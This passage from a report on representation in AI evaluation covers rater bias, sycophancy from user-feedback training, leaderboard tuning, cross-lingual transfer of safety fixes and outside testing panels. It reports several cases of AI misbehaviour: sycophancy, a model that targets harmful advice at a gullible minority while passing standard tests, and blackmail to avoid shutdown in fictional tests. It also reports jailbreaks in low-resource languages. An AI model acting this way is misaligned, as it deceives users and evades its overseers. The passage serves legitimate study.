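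The choice of raters affects how a model behaves after training. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, then trained separate copies of seven models on different groups' ratings. On measures of emotional awareness or toxicity, models scored 5.0 percentage points better when trained on ratings from liberals rather than conservatives, 4.7 points better with White rather than Black raters, and 3.4 points better with female rather than male raters. Each group supplied the same number of ratings, so the amount of data doesn't explain the differences.

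"Better" here means better on the researchers' own measures, not that one group has better values. Black and conservative participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than White and liberal participants had, so they may have seen less need for change. The results also depended on how the researchers combined the ratings, since keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than training on the majority vote.

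### What users reward

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, excessively agreeable, or sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this change, combined with others, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

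The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway. The user trial couldn't provide an independent check because thumbs ratings were among its measures, and a model trained to get more approval will do well on those.

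The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. According to Dai and colleagues, users complained online that ChatGPT was endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Dai and colleagues consider the public complaints essential to this decision. OpenAI says user feedback was among the signals it was monitoring, but doesn't say how much weight it gave the public posts.

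In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". That is plausible, since a user can give an answer a thumbs-up and later regret following it. But OpenAI published no comparison of the update with and without these ratings, so it is unknown how much they contributed to the sycophancy.

Meta's experiment with hearts comes closer to isolating the effect. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a model that differed only in how much weight the training gave to predicted hearts, and randomly assigned users to them. Compared with the version that gave hearts no weight, the moderate-weight version received 9.7% more hearts and the high-weight version 28% more. Both scored worse on safety, and the high-weight version was also noticeably less helpful. Too much weight on hearts could produce a model that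 kept ending its messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" The program that predicted hearts also tended to give low scores to proper refusals, because users rarely give hearts to refusals.

Another team that builds chatbots for the public found similar problems (*CharacterFlywheel*, 2026). Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common, but not when the chatbot asked a clarifying question. A program trained on these ratings therefore scored long answers higher than clarifying questions. This could be dangerous when a mother asks about fever medicine, because a careful chatbot would first ask how much her child weighs. The team stopped using the ratings as a direct reward and kept them only as an extra score for choosing among candidate answers.

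### A vulnerable minority that gives good ratings

Training on ratings can also lead a model to harm people who give them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users told a therapy chatbot about harmful things they wanted to do, such as taking drugs. Most rated sound advice highly, but a few rated encouragement highly.

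When only 2% of the users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions. It encouraged their harmful plans and continued to give everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions implied that these users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held when the researchers left out such hints.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original, presumably because their questions lacked the cues that triggered the harmful behavior. The researchers also tried adding ordinary safety examples in a version of the experiment where every user rewarded encouragement. Even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful advice, but the model's test scores improved.

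In the model by Hashimoto and colleagues, harmed users leave and the company loses their data. In this experiment, they stay and give high ratings, so a company that tracked only satisfaction and retention would think it was serving them well. The experiment shows that training can produce this behavior, but another AI model simulated the users, and the researchers had decided in advance that some would reward harm. It is unknown how many real users would reward it.

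### Tuning to one platform's voters

Developers can also train for the taste of people who are not their own users. Chatbot Arena is a public website where anyone can enter a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its ranking has been very influential in the industry. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions of its models there in the run-up to Llama 4's release. The website allowed some companies to test privately and publish only their best score.

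Picking the highest-scoring of many versions selects for luck as well as for the voters' taste. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. If 27 equally good versions had scores as noisy as these, the highest score would be about 20 points too high by chance.

The researchers also trained three copies of a model on different amounts of data from the website. They tested each against Llama 3.1 8B on difficult prompts from the same site, with GPT-4o as the judge. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

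| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, did not improve. A developer can therefore gain a lot on the platform's own prompts, but MMLU is a poor test of whether the answers also got better for other people, because conversation data might make a model more pleasant for everyone without teaching it any facts. A better check would have compared the three copies on prompts from people who had never used the website.

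Those people may want different things. Singh and colleagues write that software developers are overrepresented among the site's users, and that a sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticize and had its own models in the ranking.

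### How much of the loop researchers have observed

Researchers have directly measured some links in these loops. Ali and colleagues changed who did the rating and got different models, and when Meta changed the weight on user ratings, its chatbot behaved differently. The link between bad service and leaving has weaker support. Han and colleagues found that giving hearts to a share of answers ten percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. The same increase in the share of thumbs-down ratings was associated with 7% lower odds.

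Enthusiastic people may both give more hearts and stay longer, so the correlation between hearts and staying doesn't prove that better answers kept them. The figures also combine all users, so they can't show whether badly served groups leave faster.

The next step, in which a group's departure makes the model worse for those who remain, is mostly inferred. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated it for simpler systems, and none of the chatbot studies followed a group through several generations of a model. The effect may be weaker for large chatbots, because much of their ability in a language comes from public text that stays available when its speakers stop using the product. It also doesn't apply to a rejected job applicant, who was never a user.

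A large chatbot company could test the whole feedback loop with its own records. For each language, it could compare how many speakers left after an update, how much of the next round's feedback came from those who stayed, and how well the next model performed on a test that did not depend on user ratings.

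## Whether fixes reach people who were not measured

Skewed measurement does little damage if a fix for one group also helps everyone else. In the invented example where Swahili speakers were 10% of the people a chatbot affected, halving the Swahili failures lowered the overall failure rate by 2.0 percentage points, a larger drop than from halving the English failures. But if the English fix also halves the failures in Spanish and Swahili, it lowers the rate by 4.1 points, and Swahili speakers gain the most. The company would then be right to start with English, where it has the most test data and raters.

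The best reason to think that coverage gaps matter less than they seem is that fixes can reach people who were not measured. Some fixes do spread widely, but nearly all the evidence for this concerns harms that exist in every society.

### Training in some languages and testing in others

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained six language models on 24,576 examples, all in English. Each example contained a prompt, a toxic continuation and a harmless one, and the training taught the models to prefer the harmless one. They then gave the models toxic prompts in 17 languages, sampled 25 continuations of each, and counted how often at least one was toxic.

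For mGPT, the smallest model, that share fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. For Llama 3 8B, it fell from 64.2% to 20.1%. The larger models improved less, probably because the researchers adjusted less than 2% of their parameters. All six models also became somewhat less fluent.

To find out why English training had worked in other languages, the researchers looked inside mGPT. Each neuron in the part they studied adds

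σ(k · x) × v

to the model's calculation. Here x is the model's internal representation of the text so far, k is the pattern to which the neuron responds, and v makes certain next words more likely. The function σ keeps the result near zero unless x resembles k. The researchers found 36 neurons, out of 196,608, that responded to toxic prompts and promoted toxic words, often in several languages at once. Turning these neurons down by hand cut the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032, and the English training had turned them down too. A fix of this kind helps Korean speakers only if a toxic Korean prompt produces an x similar to that of its English translation.

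This similarity varied between languages. The researchers measured it by testing how reliably a program could match a sentence to its English translation using only the model's internal representations. Toxicity fell more in languages where the program was more reliable, with a correlation of 0.73, which accounts for about half of the variation between languages. The fix worked least well in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the languages with the least text in mGPT's training data.

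These models are now very old, and they only continued text instead of answering requests. The program that scored toxicity didn't support low-resource languages, so the experiment left out the people the fix is least certain to reach. Li and colleagues also note that earlier research found much less spread when models were trained to refuse harmful requests. Avoiding toxic words may require less understanding than recognizing a dangerous request.

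Newer evidence on refusals is more encouraging. Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, trained Google's Gemma-2-9B on harmful requests paired with safe answers, translated into several languages. Each time, they left one language out of training and tested the model in that language. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer in two translated tests.

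| Language left out | AdvBench-x, before | AdvBench-x, after | MultiJail, before | MultiJail, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bengali | 4.8% | 1.4% | 13.0% | 7.3% |
| Korean | 4.8% | 0.6% | 10.2% | 1.9% |
| Afrikaans | 2.7% | 0.2% | 4.4% | 2.9% |
| Hungarian | 2.1% | 0.6% | 9.2% | 4.4% |
| Nepali | 3.9% | 0.6% | 13.7% | 2.9% |
| Average | 3.7% | 0.7% | 10.1% | 3.9% |

On average, unsafe answers fell by 82% on one test and 62% on the other, although the model had seen no safety examples in the language during this training. Bengali kept more than half of its failures on MultiJail. (So did Afrikaans, but it had few to begin with.)

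The experiment shows that a fix made in several languages can carry over to another. This is easier than carrying it over from English alone, since the model tested in Nepali, for instance, could have learned from examples in Bengali, a related language. A model that refused every request would also score well in this table, so a developer would need to check how the model responds to harmless requests too.

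Miao and colleagues argue that refusals spread through connections between neurons that English shares with other languages. When they disabled these connections in the Chinese model Qwen3-8B, unsafe answers to AdvBench-x requests in languages other than English rose from 32.5% to 91.7%. Disabling the same number of random connections changed almost nothing. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) also focuses on neurons that several languages share. But the choice of connections may matter less when repairing a model. When the researchers trained random connections in Llama 3.1 8B on the translated examples, its unsafe answers on MultiJail fell from 31.9% to 9.0%. Training the connections they had picked out lowered the rate to 5.0%, so most of the improvement came from the examples.

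*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives less reason for optimism about shared representations. It found that, within a language, models represented literal translations of harmful prompts and versions adapted to the local culture similarly, but that both sets of representations were only weakly connected to those the models use for safety in English. This evidence is correlational, so it doesn't prove that the weak connection causes unsafe answers.

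### Teaching reasons instead of test cases

A fix also has to work in situations that differ from the training examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied this using fictional dilemmas, such as one in which a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. The researchers trained copies of it on different datasets, whose size they measured in tokens (short words or parts of words).

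| Training data | Tokens | Misbehavior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No extra training | 0 | 22% |
| The model behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in its answers | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| The model advises users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that resembled the test, and it did better on a broader set of automated audits. Training on dilemmas like those in the test reduced misbehavior on the test but not on the audits. Anthropic had used such dilemmas to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never resorted to blackmail in the test but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

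In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about AIs that behave well. The training cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

A developer that adds fifty Swahili prompts to both its tests and its training data could have the same problem as Sonnet 4.5. Its Swahili score would improve, but Swahili speakers who asked other questions might still get bad answers. Similarly, face-analysis companies nearly closed the gap in guessing sex but not in guessing age.

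Kutasov and colleagues held out situations, not groups of people. Their results suggest that explaining to a model why prejudice is wrong might generalize further than correcting one stereotype at a time, but they didn't test whether a fix made for Black Americans also helps Dalits.

Other researchers at Anthropic are less confident that fixes generally spread. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the success of the advice data, since a few methods can work well even if most don't.

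How a fix spreads also depends on what the model learned before the fix. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents that described different principles, then gave both the same alignment training. The models generalized to different values. A developer therefore can't assume that a fix will spread in a new model just because it spread in an old one.

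### Stereotypes in Indian languages

*Safety Alignment Illusion* (Bhatnagar, 2026) tested whether models are more prejudiced in Indian languages than in English. It used 2,604 prompts about caste, religion, region, spoken language, economic status and combinations of these. A panel of 20 teachers, academics and native speakers reviewed the stereotypes. GPT-4o translated the prompts from English into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Tamil and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English), and native speakers corrected the translations.

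Bhatnagar tested whether six open models treat a stereotyped word as more natural than its opposite, such as "quarrelsome" rather than "compromising" in a sentence about a Sikh. A higher score means a stronger preference for the stereotype.

| Language | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Bengali | 1.46 |
| Hindi | 1.41 |
| English | 1.40 |
| Marathi | 1.39 |
| Tamil | 1.38 |
| Hinglish | 1.30 |

Bhatnagar concludes that English had the lowest bias, significantly below each of the other languages. This is hard to reconcile with the averages, which rank English third. The averages count every preference for the opposite of a stereotype as zero, while the significance tests may have kept them as negative values, which could explain the discrepancy. The effect of language was very small, at 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison between languages is also imprecise, because the scores are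 averages per token and models tend to split words in Indian languages into more tokens than English words.

The study also covered four commercial embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that programs can search by meaning. These models showed the reverse pattern, with the strongest stereotypes in English, although only the difference from Bengali is clear.

Bhatnagar attributes the gap in the open models to safety training that focuses on English. But those models include GPT-2, which predates routine safety training, so its differences between languages must have another cause. More importantly, Bhatnagar didn't train any models, and a single measurement can't show whether a fix spread. Testing a model on the same prompts before and after safety training in English could show this.

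### Universal and local harms

Bomb-making instructions are dangerous in every country, and a request for them means the same thing in English and Yoruba. A model that learned to refuse the request in English therefore has a fair chance of refusing it in Yoruba, if it handles Yoruba well. The main obstacle is weak ability in the language. Lemofouet and colleagues report that most studies attribute poor transfer between languages to too little text in the new language during the model's original training. Some scripts and complex word forms add to the difficulty because models break such words into fragments.

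Other harms depend on local facts. A model can learn from English examples never to recommend poison and still recommend a toxic product sold in Hausa-speaking areas, because it doesn't know that the product is toxic. More English safety training won't supply that fact. Advice on fever medicine requires both general and local knowledge, since an overdose is dangerous everywhere but the right number of spoonfuls depends on the strength of the local syrup.

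GPT-5 clearly associated Dalits with cleaning sewers, so it had learned about caste, but it may not apply the principle that stereotyping is wrong to caste. Training against racial stereotypes could help if the model treated caste prejudice as the same kind of wrong, but researchers would have to test whether it does.

A fix also can't spread until someone has made it. If a harm occurs only in one society and nobody measures it there, no developer will find it by testing other groups. For example, Americans are unlikely to complain that a chatbot is biased against graduates of Korean universities outside Seoul.

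The experiments on spread provide little evidence about such local harms. Miao and colleagues used translated requests. Li, Yong and Bach included some prompts written to provoke toxic answers specific to a culture, but didn't analyze them separately. In their review, Lemofouet and colleagues describe a guard model trained on culturally adapted data in nine languages. In non-English tests, it beat models trained on translated English data, and it also worked in languages that were not in its training data. Local examples may therefore also help people outside the group that supplied them.

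Training can also spread damage. In another study in the review, training a model on harmless text in a new language weakened its existing safeguards. A company that improves its chatbot's Hausa should therefore repeat its safety tests in other languages.

### Why falling failure rates can mislead

Comparing an old failure rate in some language with a newer, lower one can be a misleading way to argue that fixes spread, as the next table shows. All the figures are for Llama 3.1 8B without any extra safety training.

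| Test | English | Bengali | Swahili |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaikwad, HarmBench requests | 0% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| Miao and colleagues, AdvBench-x | 1.5% | 40.1% | 48.6% |
| Miao and colleagues, MultiJail | 14.6% | 49.5% | 37.8% |

Someone who mistook the AdvBench-x figures for old results and Gaikwad's for new ones would conclude that developers had fixed almost three quarters of the Bengali failures, even though the model had not changed. The ranking of the languages also depends on the test, since Swahili looks worse than Bengali on AdvBench-x but better on MultiJail.

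The same test can also give different results. Miao and colleagues report that, before training, Gemma gave unsafe answers to 20.3% of the Bengali requests in MultiJail in their main comparison, but to 13.0% in the experiment that left languages out. This difference is larger than the improvement the experiment found in Bengali, so that result needs repeating.

In comparisons across years, the models, attacks and judges have usually all changed too. GPT-5.6 Luna's small safety gap between English and African languages could mean that fixes now spread well, or that OpenAI trained the model directly in those languages.

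### Holding groups out in advance

A developer could separate these explanations with an experiment. Before any training, outsiders would choose several languages and social groups to hold out, and people from those groups would write tests. The developer would then make three copies of one model, leaving the first unrepaired, training the second on failures from the measured groups only, and training the third on failures from the held-out groups as well. Both repaired copies should get the same number of examples, so that the third doesn't do better just because it had more training.

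If the failure rates of the three copies for a held-out group are e₀, e₁ and e₂, the transfer of the fix to that group is

transfer = (e₀ − e₁) / (e₀ − e₂)

Suppose the first copy fails on 40% of Swahili prompts, the second on 28% and the third on 16%. The failure rate falls by 12 points in the second copy and 24 in the third, so transfer is 12/24, or 50%. The fix made for other groups gave Swahili speakers half the benefit of a fix that included them. The 95% confidence interval is about 20% to 80% with 200 separate prompts for each copy, and about 36% to 64% with 1,000.

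Miao and colleagues came closest to this design. Gemma's Bengali failure rate on MultiJail was 4.1% after training that included Bengali and 7.3% after training that left it out. But the two experiments started from different failure rates, so comparing them doesn't reliably measure transfer.

The evaluators would need to calculate transfer separately for universal and local harms. If it were close to 100% for both, developers could reasonably test in fewer languages and spend the savings on repairs. If it were high for bomb instructions but low for caste prejudice, they could rely on English-language tests for much of the work on bomb instructions but would need Indian testers for caste prejudice. The same people should judge all three copies without knowing which is which, and the tests should include harmless requests to catch over-blocking.

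The developer shouldn't see the held-out tests until the end, or it could train on similar prompts. It should then fix the failures the tests reveal, so the next experiment will need new groups.

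## Proposals for measuring a wider population

A developer that holds groups out of training and later tests its model on them needs outsiders who can write the tests. Somebody has to recruit and pay them, keep their tests secret and get the developer to act on the results. Researchers, local organizations, governments and lawmakers have each proposed or tried ways to do part of this.

### Declaring what a test leaves out

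The cheapest proposal is the coverage statement, in which the authors of a benchmark would declare what it represents and what it leaves out, as Gaikwad suggests. For an invented test, it could look like this:

| Item | Statement |
| --- | --- |
| Purpose | To check whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice about medicines |
| Languages | 900 prompts in English, 200 in Hindi, 100 in Swahili |
| Countries | United States, India and Kenya; no drug names or rules from elsewhere |
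| Authors | American doctors wrote the English prompts and Kenyan nurses the Swahili ones; the Hindi prompts are translations that one native speaker checked |
| Left out | Spoken questions, mixed languages, Hindi in Latin letters, products sold only in Tanzania |
| Smallest group | 100 Swahili prompts; even with no failures, the true failure rate could be about 3% |
| Results by group | By language, but not by age, sex or caste |
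| Unsuitable for | Claims about other languages or about children who use the chatbot themselves |

A developer who cited this test as evidence that its chatbot was safe in Tanzania would be contradicting the test's authors.

The people writing such a statement already know most of what belongs in it, so it might take them a day. But they can't list a missing harm they have never heard of, a problem Gaikwad also sees in automated red teams. Someone else also has to check the statement. For example, Onuoha and colleagues found a Hausa project that advertised thousands of labelled tweets in a folder that doesn't exist.

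### Tests written and kept locally

Local test writers can fill some of the gaps that a coverage statement reveals. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of tuberculosis, which is common in India but much rarer in most Western countries, so an AI health test translated from English may neglect questions that Indian patients often have. Microsoft and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project built a test suite called Samiksha with Indian community health workers, who knew the words people use for their symptoms and how long an answer they want.

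The industry consortium MLCommons is doing this on a larger scale. According to its *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026), its partners have developed more than 7,000 text-and-image prompts for four places in Asia. Each prompt exists in English and at least one local language. MLCommons' *AILuminate Multimodal* stresses that the prompts were developed for local relevance and checked by native speakers, not simply translated. The partners include universities and government bodies in Singapore, India and South Korea, but also Google and Microsoft, which could use the test to score their own models.

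Sabadin and colleagues want test sets that communities own and no single company controls. They also want funders to pay for native-speaker data on scams, coercion and the grooming of children, because almost none exists outside a few languages. (All three researchers run or advise a company that develops software to detect such behavior, so they have an interest in this.)

Publishing a test lets outsiders check it, but it also lets developers train on it, even by accident if they collect their training data from the web. A local university could publish a fifth of its prompts as examples and keep the rest secret. If a model then passed 90% of 400 public prompts and 75% of 400 equally difficult secret ones, the difference would be far too large to be due to chance, and the developer would probably have trained on the public prompts or something very similar.

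Secret prompts also leak, because a tester who sends them to a company's online service gives the company a copy. The university could require the company to delete them, or the university could write new ones each year. With an open model, the university can run the test on its own computers.

### Privacy and the right to refuse

Collecting data about a small group can expose its members. IBM created a dataset called Diversity in Faces to help face recognition work better for more kinds of people. The photos came from Flickr, where users had licensed them for public use. Raji and colleagues point out that neither those users nor the people in the photos had agreed to be in a face-recognition dataset.

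A balanced test puts small groups at greater risk, because it includes a larger share of their data. Raji and colleagues took equal numbers of photos of Black and White celebrities from a collection with 29,613 photos of Black people and 338,896 of White people. They write that a photo of a Black person was twice as likely to be in their test, but by these counts it was about eleven times as likely.

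Asking everyone for consent to the specific use would solve much of the problem, but it costs more. If people later withdraw, the test changes and new scores are harder to compare with old ones. Chatbot tests can often avoid the problem by using invented people in their prompts.

Consent also matters because better accuracy can make a harmful product more effective. Raji and colleagues describe a startup that signed a deal with Zimbabwe's government to collect millions of citizens' faces from security cameras and other sources without asking them. More African faces would probably make the software more accurate for Zimbabweans, but a government can also use accurate face recognition to track its critics. People in an unmeasured group may reasonably prefer that nobody build the product. Raji and colleagues therefore argue that an audit can justify stopping a product, but a good score alone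 should not justify using it. A local organization can act on this only if its contract lets it refuse to help with some uses.

### Paid standing panels

Many developers consult outsiders only occasionally. Bhatia and colleagues write that technology companies often seek external experts as an afterthought and don't tell them enough about what happened to their advice. This participation is token because it lets a company say it consulted people without giving them any influence.

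AI developers could pay a standing panel, made up of the same people each month, to test and judge their models. Suppose a company recruits 20 people in each of 50 languages and pays each of them $20 an hour for four hours a month. Their pay would total $960,000 a year, before recruitment and supervision costs. If each conversation takes 23 minutes, as in Google DeepMind's STAR experiment, the panel could test and judge about 200 conversations per language each month. That would give it a better than 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 2% of conversations. A leading AI company could easily afford this, and smaller developers could share a panel.

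Recruitment is difficult because people who volunteer to test chatbots tend to use them already. The Pew Research Center, a polling organization, mails invitations to randomly chosen American addresses, which also reaches people who would never have volunteered. A panel chosen this way could include people who are affected by AI without using it, such as rejected job applicants. But random invitations are a slow way to find small groups. If a group makes up 1% of the population and one person in ten accepts, recruiting 20 members takes about 20,000 invitations. Community organizations can find members faster, though these organizations mostly know people who are active in the community.

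A panel can still be token if the company chooses all the subjects and ignores the answers. Members would have more influence if they could choose some of the subjects, publish their findings and demand a written reply. They would also need to reach the teams that work on responsible AI. Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024) observe in *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that multinational companies often keep these teams at their American headquarters. A Kenyan who complains to the regional office may therefore reach only sales staff.

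### Joint tests by governments

Governments can pay for tests in languages that companies neglect. Several have set up AI safety institutes, and in 2024 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes began joint tests of models. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes a first trial led by the United States, Britain and Singapore. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

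*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test by eight countries and the European Union. The participants started with 699 English prompts from three public test sets, on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, other crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). They translated the prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, partly by machine, and native speakers checked the translations. Singapore then gave the prompts to two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. Another AI model and human reviewers judged the answers.

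The reviewers considered 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. Scores in most languages were slightly lower than in English, by at most about 10 to 15 points. Jailbreaking was the weakest category, and in Japanese, Korean and Swahili at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best-scoring language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

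The most useful result is about the AI judge, because many other multilingual tests rely on one. Its ratings differed from the human reviewers' on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones, but on at most 5% of the answers in four of the ten languages. It often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. In one prompt, a user who had a lock of a named man's hair asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The answer explained what the test required and recommended legal advice. The AI judge accepted it, but the human reviewer thought it encouraged the user.

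Each institute judged the answers in its own languages, so stricter reviewers could have made their language look less safe. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the differences in judgment between English and other languages to real differences in the answers, but reviewer strictness could explain some of the rest. They also used results from only one run per language.

Coverage also varied among the ten languages. Canada's institute translated only 148 of the 699 prompts into Cantonese and left out the jailbreaking prompts, on which models did worst elsewhere. It translated the selected prompts for Hong Kong but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, which made some prompts invalid.

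Vij and colleagues don't reveal which model got which score, which removes the public pressure that seems to have worked on face-analysis companies. But naming companies can make their products harder to audit again. Raji and colleagues report that after the face-analysis audits, IBM withdrew face recognition from its public service and Kairos put its product behind an expensive paywall. This risk is a weaker reason for secrecy when the models are open, since anyone can download and test them.

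Such a test mainly requires reviewers' time. Two models produce 1,398 answers to 699 prompts, so at three minutes per answer, one reviewer needs about 70 hours per language. Iradukunda also wants governments to share reports of AI incidents through the network.

### Singapore's red-teaming challenges

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) avoided the limits of translated prompts by having specialists from each country agree on the most important kinds of prejudice there before testing began. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes how 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology came to Singapore from nine Asian countries in November 2024 to look for these prejudices in Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 70B and two smaller models. They acted as ordinary users and tested the models in English and in their own languages.

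The participants flagged 2,209 answers, and trained reviewers accepted 1,335 of them as biased. In 86.1% of the accepted cases, a single message was enough to produce the biased answer. Flattering questions, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people, were particularly effective.

Of the accepted cases, 69.4% were in regional languages and 30.6% in English. IMDA considers this a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English. The split is weak evidence for this, because it also depends on how many attempts people made in each language and how well they spoke it. Calculating a failure rate for each language would require the number of attempts.

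Drawing on local knowledge, India added caste to the list of categories, and South Korea added physical appearance. But none of the nine countries put disability or sexual orientation among its main concerns. Specialists can overlook minorities in their own country, so choosing participants by nationality alone is too crude.

In December 2024, 308 people took part in a 12-day online version of the Singapore event. Reviewers accepted 61% of the answers participants flagged, almost the same share as in Singapore. But the online participants found only about six accepted cases each, compared with about 25 each at the half-day event. Paying for travel may be worthwhile, although the specialists' expertise probably also contributed to the difference. IMDA says human red teaming takes so many resources that the agency is looking for ways to automate it. IMDA also plans to turn the results into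 benchmarks.

The next challenge brought together more than 80 people from 14 countries, who tried to make simulated apps leak secret information. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a participant who needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques to get the secret in English. In Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, the same app revealed it immediately when the participant asked whether it knew any special words. This is a single example, and IMDA also found that apps sometimes responded differently to the same prompt.

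### The New Delhi commitments

In February 2026, India hosted an international AI summit at which companies promised to do more of this testing themselves. TelecomLive's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and four Indian companies as signatories. They committed to produce evidence on how people use AI and how it affects jobs, and to strengthen evaluations across languages and cultures. Both commitments are voluntary, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

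Some relevant work is under way, but it is hard to attribute to the commitments. Anthropic is building tests of agriculture and law for Indian users with the Indian company Karya, the Collective Intelligence Project and local nonprofits, and intends to publish them. It announced this shortly before the companies signed the commitments. OpenAI also published its Indian benchmark, IndQA, before the summit.

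In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, published *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, which gives guidance on multilingual tests for advanced cyber risks and risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Such tests are valuable, but they won't show whether a chatbot insults Dalits.

Companies would give better evidence of delivery by publishing results for each language before and after they try to improve a model. Bhatia and colleagues want companies to publish detailed results regularly and to tell the communities they consulted what has changed. They also want independent tests, because companies that offer researchers access can choose who gets it. Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* similarly calls for standardized monitoring, with tools to let governments, researchers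 and communities check the results themselves.

Open Future's *What Delhi revealed about the challenge of AI sovereignty* raises the more basic objection that the commitments take the spread of AI for granted and measure its effects afterwards, instead of first deciding whether and where people need it. This objection applies to most of the proposals here. For example, a panel of rejected borrowers could help make a loan algorithm fairer, but some of them might prefer that a person make the decision.

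### Women in American drug trials

Voluntary promises are easy to break, so some reformers want the law to require broader testing. Drug trials offer a precedent. In 1977, mainly to protect unborn children, the US Food and Drug Administration advised companies to exclude women who could become pregnant from most early trials, which help determine the dose. Many women took part in later trials, so Gaikwad somewhat overstates the problem in writing that for sixteen years, data on doses, benefits and side effects came from a mostly male population.

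The FDA reversed this policy in 1993 and told companies to analyze their results by sex. That same year, Congress passed a law requiring researchers to include women and minorities in clinical research funded by the National Institutes of Health. In 1998, the FDA required applications for new drugs to present data on safety and effectiveness by sex, age and race.

Women's participation in trials improved, but unevenly. In 2001, Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office reviewed recent drug applications and found that women made up slightly more than half of participants overall but only 22% in the small early safety studies. They also criticized the FDA for poor oversight of how companies presented and analyzed sex differences.

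The FDA approved the sleeping pill zolpidem in 1992 but did not halve the recommended dose for women until 2013. By then, data showed that eight hours after a 10-milligram dose, about 15% of women and 3% of men still had enough of the drug in their blood to impair their driving. As with pulse oximeters, correcting the problem required someone to compare results between groups and act on the difference, as well as include each group in the data.

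The FDA has an advantage over most AI regulators because a company can't sell a new drug until the agency approves it. An AI developer can usually release a chatbot without anyone's permission, so a law that requires developers to report results by group needs another form of enforcement.

### Laws that require results by group

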